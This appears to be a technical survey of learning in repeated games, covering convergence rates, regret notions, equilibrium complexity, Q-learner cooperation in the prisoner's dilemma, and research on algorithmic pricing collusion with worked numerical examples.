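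Poor coverage can hurt a learner even when its opponent never changes. In *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, Mirani and McAvoy (2021) let one player follow its payoff gradient against a fixed memory-one opponent. In one of their games, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets −1. From 100,000 random starting strategies, about 84% of runs reached the best possible average payoff of 2.79, and the others stopped at 2.67 or 2. In the runs that stopped at 2, both players always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so play stayed there. The learner's probabilities of cooperating after the other three outcomes then had no effect on its payoff, so their gradients were zero.

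The problem can be worse in a standard prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against one opponent whose strategy was close to grim trigger, about 61% of runs ended with the learner always defecting and earning 1.06 a round, although cooperating would have earned 2.57. These opponents are hand-picked, and Mirani and McAvoy found that most random memory-one opponents in this game did not produce several endpoints and that mistakes in carrying out the strategy removed some of the inefficiency.

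Errors also help because they make the long-run pattern of play unique. Without them, it may depend on how the game began, as *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) points out. How quickly the players forget the beginning depends on memory length. An error rate of 1% is equivalent to each player tossing a fair coin instead of following its strategy in 2% of rounds, and both do so in the same round with probability 0.0004. For memory-one players, the past has no influence after such a round, so the effect of the beginning lasts about 2,500 rounds on average. Players who remember two rounds need two such rounds in a row, which takes about 6 million rounds on average.

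Liu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for any number of players and any memory length, but it is very loose. For two memory-one players with 1% errors, it guarantees forgetting only after about 10⁶¹ rounds. The difference between 10⁶¹ and 2,500 comes more from the proof than from the game, and any rate built on this bound would include a constant of that size.

### Errors change the equilibria

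Adding errors to ensure coverage also changes the game the players are learning. The next table shows the long-run average payoff when both players use the same strategy, and whether the pair is still an equilibrium with 1% errors. Without errors, all five pairs are equilibria if the players care about long-run average payoffs and every strategy except always-defect opens by cooperating.

| Strategy of both players | Payoff without errors | Payoff with 1% errors | Still an equilibrium? |
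|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1.00 | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 1.94 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 1.97 | Yes |

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation until both players make the opposite mistake in the same round. Cooperation lasts about 50 rounds and then takes 10,000 rounds to return. Two tit-for-tat players echo each mistake back and forth and cooperate only half the time. Either player would do better by cooperating unconditionally, which would earn it 1.95, so tit-for-tat is no longer a best reply to itself. Generous tit-for-tat avoids the echo by forgiving a defection with probability about 0.66 here.

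How much the errors matter depends on the players' patience. With γ = 0.9, payoffs beyond the first few dozen rounds hardly count, and two grim-trigger players who start by cooperating still expect a total of 16.8 instead of 20. Patient players lose almost everything, and the folk theorem supports the widest range of outcomes for these same players.

Adding errors does not restore monotonicity either. With a 1% error rate, always-defect and generous tit-for-tat are both equilibria, but at the midpoint between them each player earns 0.8 and could earn 0.995 by always defecting.

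### Regret counts a gain that does not exist

The rates for coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) depend on regret, which is calculated with the opponents' recorded moves held fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, each player earns 0.6 a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator 0. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout have linear regret, because defecting against the other's recorded cooperation would have earned each of them 0.4 more per round.

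After 1,000 rounds of mutual tit-for-tat, each player has earned 600. Always defecting would have earned 1,000 if the opponent's moves had stayed the same, so each player's regret is 400. But a tit-for-tat opponent would have defected from the second round on, so always defecting would have earned only 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, which is 399.2 less than the player got.

Liu and colleagues prove that hardly any deviation from mutual tit-for-tat raises a player's total payoff. Defecting in one round gains 0.4 immediately, but the opponent then defects in the next round, and the player loses more than it gained. If the player would cooperate in that next round, defecting now gives it 1 over the two rounds instead of 1.2. If it would defect in that next round, defecting now gives it 1.2 instead of 1.6. A defection in the last round keeps the 0.4 because no round follows. The player's true missed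 gain over the whole game is therefore 0.4, however many rounds they play.

With these payoffs, defecting beats cooperating by at least 0.2 in every round, so a player whose regret never exceeds R can cooperate in at most 5R rounds in expectation. MORM, the constant-regret rule of Soleymani and Piliouras, has a regret bound of about 366 in this game, so two players who use it will each cooperate in at most about 1,830 rounds in expectation, even if they play forever. A smaller regret bound forces them into mutual defection sooner, with a payoff of 0.2 a round. The theorem about convergence to a CCE still holds, but it applies to the one-shot game, not to the repeated game in which tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

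Regret is still a useful benchmark when no player has much effect on what the others do next, because holding their behaviour fixed is then a good approximation. The approximation is bad when two players watch and respond to each other. Other measures, such as policy regret, let the opponents respond to the deviation, but they are much harder to minimise.

### Converging to which equilibrium?

Repeated games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so knowing that play converges is not enough to know the payoffs. In the same donation game, for example, always-defect yields 0 and grim trigger yields 20. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) summarises what happens when a Q-learner that remembers one round plays against a copy of itself. (Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each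 state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.) For patient players with little exploration, exactly three strategies are consistent with their own value estimates: always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. All three are subgame-perfect equilibria.

Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium from the start of the game, but it is not subgame perfect. After a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. In the donation game, the player who cooperated can expect 11.1 from following tit-for-tat at that point, but 20 from cooperating once more and returning to mutual cooperation. That player therefore does better by not retaliating.

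With errors the equilibria are even more numerous. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study reactive strategies, which cooperate with probability p if the other player has just cooperated and q if it has just defected. If player 2 uses such a strategy and player 1 cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)x. In the donation game, player 1 therefore earns on average

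3[q + (p − q)x] − x = 3q + [3(p − q) − 1]x.

If p − q is exactly 1/3, the bracket is zero and player 1 earns 3q whatever it does, so every strategy is a best reply. Any two strategies with p − q = 1/3 therefore form an equilibrium, and each player's payoff depends only on the other's q. With 1% errors, q can be anything from 0.01 to 0.657, so each player's payoff can be anything from 0.03 to 1.97, independently of the other's. Both players' gradients are zero at all these equilibria, so learners that start at one have no incentive to leave.

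Cooperative and non-cooperative equilibria both persist as memory gets longer. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), every repeated prisoner's dilemma has fully cooperative Nash equilibria at every memory length. Always-defect is also an equilibrium at every memory length.

The equilibrium that learners reach then depends on details that equilibrium theory leaves out. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 gradient learners, with the cost of cooperating set at half the benefit. When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied around the same average, it ended up at generous tit-for-tat, with almost the highest possible payoffs. A theorem that guaranteed fast convergence to some equilibrium would be consistent with both results, so we could not use it to predict whether the learners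 would earn almost nothing or almost the maximum.

Distance from equilibrium is also less informative in repeated games. In a zero-sum game, a small duality gap means both players earn close to the value of the game, but in the donation game, a gap of zero is compatible with any of the payoffs above. A useful rate for a repeated game would have to describe convergence to particular equilibria, or at least bound what the learners earn.

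### Is an equilibrium easier to compute?

The large number of equilibria in repeated games makes one easy to find when there are only two players. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find equilibria in polynomial time when players care about their average payoff. Finding an equilibrium in a one-shot two-player game is PPAD-complete. Repetition makes the problem much easier because punishing a single opponent is a zero-sum game, in which the punisher tries to minimise the opponent's payoff, and linear programming solves such games.

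With three players, two must punish the third together without a shared signal. Borgs and colleagues proved that computing how low they can hold the third player's payoff is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a graph's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Each punisher names a node and a colour. The third player wins 1 if the two answers clash, or if it correctly guesses the node a particular punisher named. If a valid colouring of the n nodes exists, the punishers can agree on it, pick nodes at random and hold the third player to 1/n. If none exists, they must sometimes clash, and the third player can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). With 100 nodes, the punishers would have to distinguish 0.01 from about 0.01003.

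Borgs and colleagues also showed that, in discounted games, players cannot get around this difficulty by finding an equilibrium that does not need the punishment. They take any game with N − 1 players and add an adviser of the kind that Foster and colleagues later used for Markov games, who earns whatever the advised player would have gained by switching. All payoffs sum to zero, and every player can guarantee itself zero, so everyone earns exactly zero in every equilibrium. Threats cannot deter anyone, because nobody has any future surplus to lose. The adviser would profit from any round in which the others were not at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so they must play one in every round.

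An algorithm for repeated games with N players therefore also solves one-shot games with N − 1 players. Conversely, an algorithm for one-shot games solves repeated games with the same number of players, because playing a one-shot equilibrium in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game. The reduction also works for approximate equilibria. For example, finding an equilibrium of the three-player repeated game to within 0.01 is enough to find an equilibrium of a two-player game to within 0.16. With γ = 0.9, a computer simulates the repeated-game strategies for about ten rounds and checks each round for an approximate equilibrium. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least one half.

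Finding a Nash equilibrium of a discounted repeated game with three or more players is therefore PPAD-complete. So, as with one-shot games, no learning rule with efficiently computable updates can reach an approximate equilibrium at a polynomial rate in every such game unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. Borgs and colleagues also conclude that if everyone else uses a no-regret rule, or any other efficient rule meant for all games, using it too is in general not a best reply in the repeated game.

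Several changes to the model make the problem easier. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that algorithms often solve games with three or more players quickly in practice, and that the problem becomes easy again if the punishers can correlate their actions. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) showed how the punishers can arrange this themselves when players are limited to a polynomial amount of computation and can remember the results of earlier coin tosses. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the game to exchange a secret random seed with public-key encryption, then use the seed to coordinate a punishment that the deviator cannot predict. An approximate equilibrium of this kind can be found in polynomial time if secure public-key encryption exists.

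These algorithms all take the complete payoff table as input. An independent learner knows at most its own payoffs, but the best way to punish an opponent depends on the opponent's payoffs. With two players, computation doesn't prevent fast convergence, but each learner still has to find out how it can punish the other, and both have to settle on the same equilibrium out of many.

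## What do learners do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and how long does it take?

In simulations, learners often settle on one of the many equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and sometimes on a cooperative one. Researchers have proved a few results about where learners end up, but much less about how long they take. Reported times are also hard to compare, because a "step" can mean one round of play or one update based on the average payoff of an infinitely long game.

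### Two Q-learners with one table

Bertrand and colleagues proved one of the few results that cover both questions. A Q-learner that remembers one round keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each action after each of the four possible previous rounds. After every round, it moves the entry for the action it has just taken a fraction α of the way towards

reward + γ × the highest entry for the new state.

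It then plays the action with the higher entry, except that with probability ε it explores by playing the other one.

In their experiments, mutual cooperation pays each player 3.6 a round and mutual defection 2. A lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. With γ = 0.6, defecting forever is worth 5 in total and cooperating forever is worth 9. The players start out defecting in every state. If they never explore, they provably learn win-stay lose-shift, provided that the initial table meets two conditions:

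- The value of cooperating after mutual defection is between 5 and 6.5.
- The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is between 6.5 and 9, and higher than the value of defecting after mutual defection.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the table gives 6 for cooperating and 7 for defecting after mutual defection, and 8 for cooperating and 8.5 for defecting after mutual cooperation.

1. Both players defect. This is worth only 5, so the entry for defecting falls from 7 towards 5. After 17 rounds it is below 6, and cooperating looks better.
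2. The players now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, a strategy called lose-shift. They alternate between the two outcomes, and the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5. It passes 8 after four rounds.
3. From round 22 on, the players always cooperate.

This works only if the initial values are optimistic. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection started below 5, the players would defect forever. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5, they would alternate forever.

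The theorem bounds the time, which is of order 1/α. With α = 0.01, the players in the example need about 210 rounds instead of 21.

The version with exploration is weaker. It shows only that, with high probability, the players reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift in order 1/α rounds, and lose-shift is not an equilibrium. The proof also works only when exploration is very rare. In the example above, its bound on the probability of success in the first phase is above zero only if ε is below about 4 in a million. In simulations, cooperation occurred with more exploration than this. Over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting, it was common when α and ε were small, and it disappeared at ε = 0.2, where win-stay lose-shift stops being an equilibrium.

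Win-stay lose-shift can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor γ exceeds a ratio that depends on the payoffs: the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here that ratio is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, so no discount factor is high enough.

The main limitation is that both players read from and write to the same table, so they are not fully independent. Without exploration, they make the same move in every round and switch to cooperation at the same moment. Two learners with separate tables would rarely switch together, and the first to cooperate would get 1.8 instead of 3.6. Bertrand and colleagues could not prove their result without the shared table. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners with separate tables moved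 between several strategies but mostly played win-stay lose-shift.

### Pairs of selfish learners

Pairs that adjust their strategies directly do much worse. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates two players with separate memory-one strategies in a donation game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. At each step, a player considers a slightly altered strategy and adopts it only if it would earn more against the other's current strategy. A run ended when neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps, which shows that small random changes had stopped helping but not that the players had reached an equilibrium.

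Of 100,000 runs from random starting strategies, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection. Pairs that started at always-defect stayed there. Most pairs cooperated when one player instead followed a rule that raises the pair's total payoff when their payoffs are about equal and otherwise narrows the gap between them. But a player needs to know the other's payoffs to follow this rule, so it is not uncoupled.

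Learning with memory is also slow because some states rarely occur. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) studies gradient ascent and replicator dynamics, a rule that increases the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage over the player's average payoff. Without memory, replicator dynamics are Hedge with infinitely small steps. The paper proves that the two rules it studies coincide for players with memory when steps are infinitely small. In its formula, a player's response to a state changes at a speed proportional to how often that state occurs. Two always-defect players who cooperate only by accident therefore hardly change their response to mutual cooperation.

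### Populations of gradient learners

The same effect determines how fast the gradient learners simulated by Wolfe and Plotkin change. Each learner cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates (reciprocity) and with probability q after its partner defects (forgiveness), where both probabilities lie between 0.001 and 0.999. In a population of defectors, others cooperate only once in 1,000 rounds, so the gradient is about −0.5 for q and −0.0005 for p. With a learning rate of 0.2, forgiveness falls by 0.1 per step and reciprocity by only 0.0001. Ten steps are enough to bring forgiveness to its minimum, while reciprocity would take about 10,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.

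The population therefore soon reaches a state in which nobody forgives, and whether cooperation recovers depends on how much reciprocity is left. Becoming more cooperative raises a learner's payoff against a player whose p − q exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, here 1/2, and lowers it against anyone else. If learning rates vary between 0.01 and 0.39, some slow learners keep a high p through the collapse, and the others gradually move towards them. If everyone learns at the rate 0.2, too little reciprocity survives for cooperation to recover.

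The learners with mixed rates had all reached the highest possible p by step 5,800, but they were still moving slowly towards generous tit-for-tat when the simulation ended after 25,000 steps. The learners with equal rates took about 1,900 steps to reach a state from which a theorem guarantees that they end up at always-defect.

That theorem guarantees that the population gets there in finitely many steps, but it gives no bound on the number. Its counterpart for cooperation holds only if forgiveness stays fixed at its minimum, and in the simulations it does not. The evidence that mixed learning rates produce cooperation is therefore mostly numerical, though it is fairly consistent for large populations. Wolfe and Plotkin moved random groups of learners away from generous tit-for-tat 500 times for each type of population. The population with mixed rates always regained its reciprocity, and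 the one with equal rates never did. In populations of ten, the outcomes were mixed.

Adding noise to the updates also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair of independent, noisy learners still ended up defecting.

Each step also uses exact long-run payoffs against everyone else. When two players are close to tit-for-tat, it takes about 500 rounds before their play no longer depends on how the game began. If learners had to measure payoffs by playing, 25,000 steps could mean more than 12 million rounds against each opponent.

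### Starting over after a disagreement

Players can also punish by restarting the relationship. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each player chooses a sequence of m actions, the last of which repeats forever. Two players follow their sequences while their moves match, and both return to their first action when their moves differ.

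With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very patient players, a stable cooperative sequence has to open with at least two rounds of defection, called a hazing period. A player who later defects against a cooperator gains 2 once but then has to repeat the hazing, and each round of it yields 2 less than mutual cooperation.

The model has an infinitely large population of learners, and the share using each sequence follows replicator dynamics, as if learners copied whoever was doing better. The same equation describes a Hedge learner with a very small step size playing against an exact copy of itself, so this model has the same limitation as the shared Q-table.

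Always-defect is stable for every m, but it attracts fewer starting points as sequences get longer. For very patient players, it attracts at most 1/(2m − 3) of all possible starting populations. This bound is one third for m = 3, where it is exact, and one eleventh for m = 7. If the players also restart by accident in 10% of rounds, the bound levels off at one seventeenth instead of going to zero.

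The cooperation that replaces always-defect is often inefficient. For m = 7, there are 16 stable cooperative sequences. In simulations from 100,000 starting points, the sequences with long hazing periods attracted the most populations. The best sequence, which has the shortest possible hazing period before cooperation, attracts fewer starting points as m grows.

Every stable sequence is exponentially stable, so a population already close to one converges to it exponentially fast. This does not bound how long the population takes to get close.

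| Learners | Proved destination | Proved time |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learners, one table, no exploration | Win-stay lose-shift, from suitable initial values | Order 1/α rounds |
| The same with a little exploration | Win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift, with high probability | Order 1/α rounds |
| Two selfish memory-one learners | None | None |
| Population of gradient learners | Always-defect, once reciprocity is low enough | Finite, without a bound |
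| Population with restarts | Not always-defect, from most starting points if m is large | Exponential, but only near a stable sequence |

### Memory can stop learners from settling

Learners face obstacles besides the many equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe also studied zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, in which players remember the previous round. They proved that this memory adds no equilibria. In the only equilibrium, each player ignores the past and randomises as in the one-shot game.

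Gradient learners without memory keep circling this equilibrium. In the simulations, learners with memory drifted away from it and spent more and more time near the boundary, where players almost always choose the same action in a given state. The paths were also very sensitive to the starting point. Changing one of a player's four starting probabilities from 0.8 to 0.801 made little difference at first, but the two paths later separated completely. An approximation near the equilibrium also shows the drift, but there is no general proof.

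Unequal memory can help learners converge. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) proves that if one player remembers the previous round and the other remembers nothing, learners who start close enough to certain equilibria converge to them. The player with memory learns to exploit the other's deviations, which makes the other player's payoff strictly concave in its own strategy and gives that player a reason to return to equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not cover the prisoner's dilemma.

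### Pricing algorithms

Price competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which a high price is cooperation and a low price is defection. The best-known simulations are in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Q-learners set prices for competing firms, and they see past prices but do not communicate. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until the algorithms' behaviour had stabilised.

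The algorithms typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still clearly above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, although prices began to rise much earlier. They chose algorithms designed to learn slowly because they were more interested in what the algorithms learn than in how fast. They stress that no theorem guarantees that several Q-learners will converge, so they could check for equilibrium only afterwards.

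Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts convergence time in the baseline case at about one million periods and explains why. With 15 possible prices per firm and one period of memory, each algorithm's Q-table has 3,375 entries, and Q-learning updates only one of them per period. Visiting each entry 20 times takes 67,500 periods of random exploration. But an algorithm cannot learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random, because that rival never punishes a price cut, so both algorithms must do most of their learning about collusion after they have largely stopped exploring.

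High prices alone do not show that algorithms have learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues point out that in earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, output fell more when the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish, which suggests that they had failed to optimise. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later examined how the results depend on the design of the algorithm. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two sets of results differ because of how the algorithms explore, and maintained that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

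Frick tested whether soft actor-critic, a more modern algorithm, learns faster. It uses neural networks to estimate the value of each price and to choose prices, so a profit observed at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The algorithm maximises average profit because discounting works badly when periods are short. A discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour multiplies profits a year away by about 10⁻⁷⁷.

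Two such algorithms could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, a twentieth of the time Q-learning needs. In 36% of cases, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a price cut usually raised profits by only hundredths of a percent, so the algorithms were close to an equilibrium without having learned to enforce it. The experiment used two identical firms with constant costs and predictable demand.

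### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. In a 2020 working-paper version, they reported that adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. This is what one would expect if high prices depend on two algorithms responding to each other.

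Margins rose gradually. Frick puts the delay at a couple of years, but a blog summary of the study, econlife's *algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), reports that the researchers thought the algorithms needed about a year. Prices at these stations changed about once an hour, which allows a rough comparison with the simulations.

| | Periods | Time at one period per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, simulated | About 1 million | 114 years |
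| Soft actor-critic, simulated | About 50,000 | 6 years |
| German petrol stations | About 9,000 to 18,000 | 1 to 2 years |

The better algorithm has closed most of the gap, but learning in the simulation is still at least three times slower than at the petrol stations. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so the stations' programs may learn quite differently from the simulated ones. Frick also notes that a delay of a couple of years matches earlier evidence on how long human sellers took to collude, so the delay alone does not show that the algorithms, rather than people, learned to collude.

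## Which techniques could give rates for repeated games?

Proofs of fast convergence rely on payoffs that are monotone or have a potential, learners who visit every state, or opponents who do not react to a player's moves. Repeated games generally break these assumptions. Several techniques replace one of these assumptions with another, and some give rates. The donation game, in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, shows how restrictive the replacements are. The discount factor is again 0.9, and the numbers for this game come from direct calculation.

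### Regret that counts the opponent's reaction

Ordinary regret holds the opponent's recorded moves fixed. Policy regret, which Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced in 2012, lets those moves change. Let the payoff uₜ in round t depend on all of the player's actions so far. Policy regret after T rounds is

maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

the shortfall against the action that would have earned the most if the player had used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. Against tit-for-tat, the benchmark is then constant cooperation, not constant defection.

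Sometimes a player cannot keep both ordinary regret and policy regret small. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz et al., 2018) proves this using an environment with actions 0 and 1. After two 1s in a row, another 1 earns 1/2 and a 0 earns 1. In all other cases the player earns nothing. A player that always plays 1 earns 1/2 a round, the highest possible average. But its ordinary regret grows by 1/2 a round because, holding the history fixed, a 0 would have earned 1 after every pair of 1s. A player with small ordinary regret can rarely play three 1s in a row, so it earns at most 1/3 a round, by repeating 1, 1, 0. Its policy regret therefore grows by at least 1/6 a round.

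The conflict disappears if both players use "stable" no-regret rules, whose strategies would hardly differ if the opponent's last m actions had been different. Hedge and the bandit rule EXP3 are stable, which keeps policy regret to order m√T. Two Hedge players in a prisoner's dilemma still end up defecting, and their policy regret is small because a few rounds of cooperation would not have changed the other player's behaviour much. Tit-for-tat is not stable, because changing the opponent's last action reverses its next move.

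Arora and colleagues also define policy equilibrium, an equilibrium concept that matches policy regret. Players with vanishing policy regret converge to the set of these equilibria, but the theorem gives no rate. The set contains every coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and other outcomes as well, so convergence to it constrains players' payoffs even less than convergence to the set of CCEs. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games with a changing state. If the adversary always plays a best response to the learner's current policy in a zero-sum game, minimising policy regret amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium.

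### Comparing whole strategies

Policy regret compares the player with a constant action. Liu and colleagues allow comparators that respond to the history of play and change over time. Their Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret) is the player's total loss minus the loss of the best such comparator. In this comparison, the opponents keep their strategies, but their actions may change in response to the comparator's. Two tit-for-tat players have an RP-Regret of at most 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Two always-defect players have none, so low RP-Regret is compatible with cooperation but does not favour it.

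Without restrictions, no player can guarantee that its RP-Regret grows more slowly than T. Liu and colleagues prove that three restrictions are necessary.

- The comparator must not change too much in total. In a guessing game, an opponent can always turn a coin to the side that the player is less likely to guess. The player is wrong at least half the time, while a comparator that changes freely guesses every coin.
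- The comparator must not remember everything. With perfect memory, a single unchanging strategy can count the rounds and look up the right guess for each one.
- The opponent must not remember everything. In one example, the opponent's opening move determines whether the player must cooperate or defect in the first round to win permanent cooperation. The opponent chooses the requirement that the player is less likely to meet, then repeats its own last move forever, so the player cannot make up for a mistake.

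That last opponent needs only one round of memory, so limiting memory length is not enough. Liu and colleagues require the influence of older rounds to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probabilities of any action after them may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − λ^(L+1)), for some λ below 1.

The paper then gives three algorithms. In the table, V is the total variation of the comparator over time, and in the last row it also includes the total variation of the opponents. The table omits constants, including factors that grow with memory.

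| Method | Average regret after T rounds | Rounds to reach 0.01 if V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convex optimisation oracle | (V/T)^(1/5) | 10 billion |
| Gradient descent on a linearised surrogate | (V/T)^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Occupancy measures | (V/T)^(1/4) | 100 million |

The first algorithm assumes an oracle, a subroutine that minimises non-convex functions. In each round it plays the strategy that would have done best recently, after a small random perturbation. It restarts every (T/V)^(2/5) rounds to keep up with a changing comparator.

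The second approach uses a weaker benchmark, Local RP-Regret, which adds up, over all rounds, what the player could have gained by changing its strategy in that round alone. These gains are linear in each round's strategy, so gradient descent can be used to minimize the regret. The idea comes from the one-shot deviation principle, which says that a strategy profile is subgame perfect if no player can gain by deviating in a single round, whatever the history.

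The third optimises an occupancy measure, the share of rounds in which each combination of recent history and joint action occurs. Average loss is linear in this measure, but the measure depends on the opponents' strategies, which the player does not control and sees only after choosing. The algorithm penalises measures that imply the wrong strategies for the opponents. Liu and colleagues show that this keeps the mismatch from building up from round to round.

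The fading-memory condition rules out most useful reciprocity. The proofs for the first two algorithms need λ to be at most 1/8 with two players, so no action's probability may vary by more than a factor of 8/7 between any two histories. If an opponent reacts only to the player's last move, the largest possible difference in their probability of cooperating is 1/15, from 8/15 after cooperation to 7/15 after defection. In the donation game, cooperation is worthwhile only if this difference exceeds 1/3. The linearised method also has a factor of 4^(m+1) for two players with two actions each, where m is the number of past rounds it takes into account. With λ = 1/8, pushing the remaining error term below 0.01 takes m = 9, and the 10,000 rounds in the table become about 10¹⁶.

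The third algorithm allows strong reactions, provided that every player puts some minimum probability on every action. But its bound contains a factor that grows with the time players need to forget the past. The general estimate of that time was about 10⁶¹ rounds with 1% errors. The algorithm also requires opponents to change slowly, which is a form of timescale separation.

All three algorithms need access to the opponents' strategies, including what the opponents would have done after histories that did not occur. They don't need the opponents' payoffs, but they still need far more information than players in a real repeated game can observe.

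### From small RP-Regret to an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if every player has small RP-Regret over a block of rounds and randomises a little after every history, repeating the block's strategies forever gives an approximate subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no player gains much from deviations that change slowly. Because everyone randomises, the effect of early play eventually fades, so a guarantee from the first round also holds after later histories.

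The corresponding theorem for Local RP-Regret requires small regret against comparators that may change without limit, which the gradient method does not provide. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for a correlated version of subgame perfection. Its error is of order T^(−2/7) after T iterations. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10 million iterations, and halving the error takes about 11 times as many. The algorithm produces a joint plan that requires a shared signal.

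Their experiments use a stag hunt, in which two players choose between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone. Both earn 1 if they hunt the stag and 0.5 if they both choose the hare. If only one hunts the stag, that player earns 0.1 and the other earns 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria of the one-shot game. Direct calculation shows that gradient learners without memory would reach the stag outcome from only 2/9 of all starting points. Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 trials from random starting strategies with one to three rounds of memory, and report that minimising Local RP-Regret led players to the better equilibrium more often. These experiments test which one-shot equilibrium players reach, so they don't show whether the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation.

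### Starting close to an equilibrium

A global rate is impossible if a game has several equilibria that each attract nearby learners, but a local rate may still exist. In *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) assume an inequality similar to monotonicity, but only near one equilibrium π\*. They call π\* second-order stationary if the players' combined gradients pull them back towards it at least in proportion to their distance. The pull is stronger near a strict equilibrium, a deterministic one where every other choice is worse to first order.

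In their model, players hold their policies fixed during an episode that ends at random, and update between episodes. Near a second-order stationary policy, the expected squared distance after n episodes is of order

- 1/n if players see noisy but unbiased gradients, and
- 1/√n if they estimate gradients from their own payoffs with REINFORCE, which multiplies an episode's total payoff by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the actions taken.

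With REINFORCE, the distance to the equilibrium therefore falls like n^(−1/4) after n episodes, so getting within 0.01 takes about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants. These rates hold for the policies in use, not for a best iterate or an average. They also hold only if the learners start close enough to the equilibrium and noise does not push them away from it. Taking small steps makes such an escape unlikely but not impossible.

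Giannou and colleagues prove that learners reach a deterministic equilibrium π\* exactly after finitely many episodes if they add up all their gradient steps and project only the total onto the valid policies. Summing the steps slows follow-the-regularised-leader rules in some zero-sum games, but here it keeps noise from pushing the players back off the equilibrium.

Repeated-game strategies can meet the strictness condition. Suppose the state is the last joint action and each match ends with probability 0.1 after every round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how much a player loses in total by departing once from the strategy both players use.

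| Strategy of both players | After mutual cooperation | After unequal moves | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (Pavlov) | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

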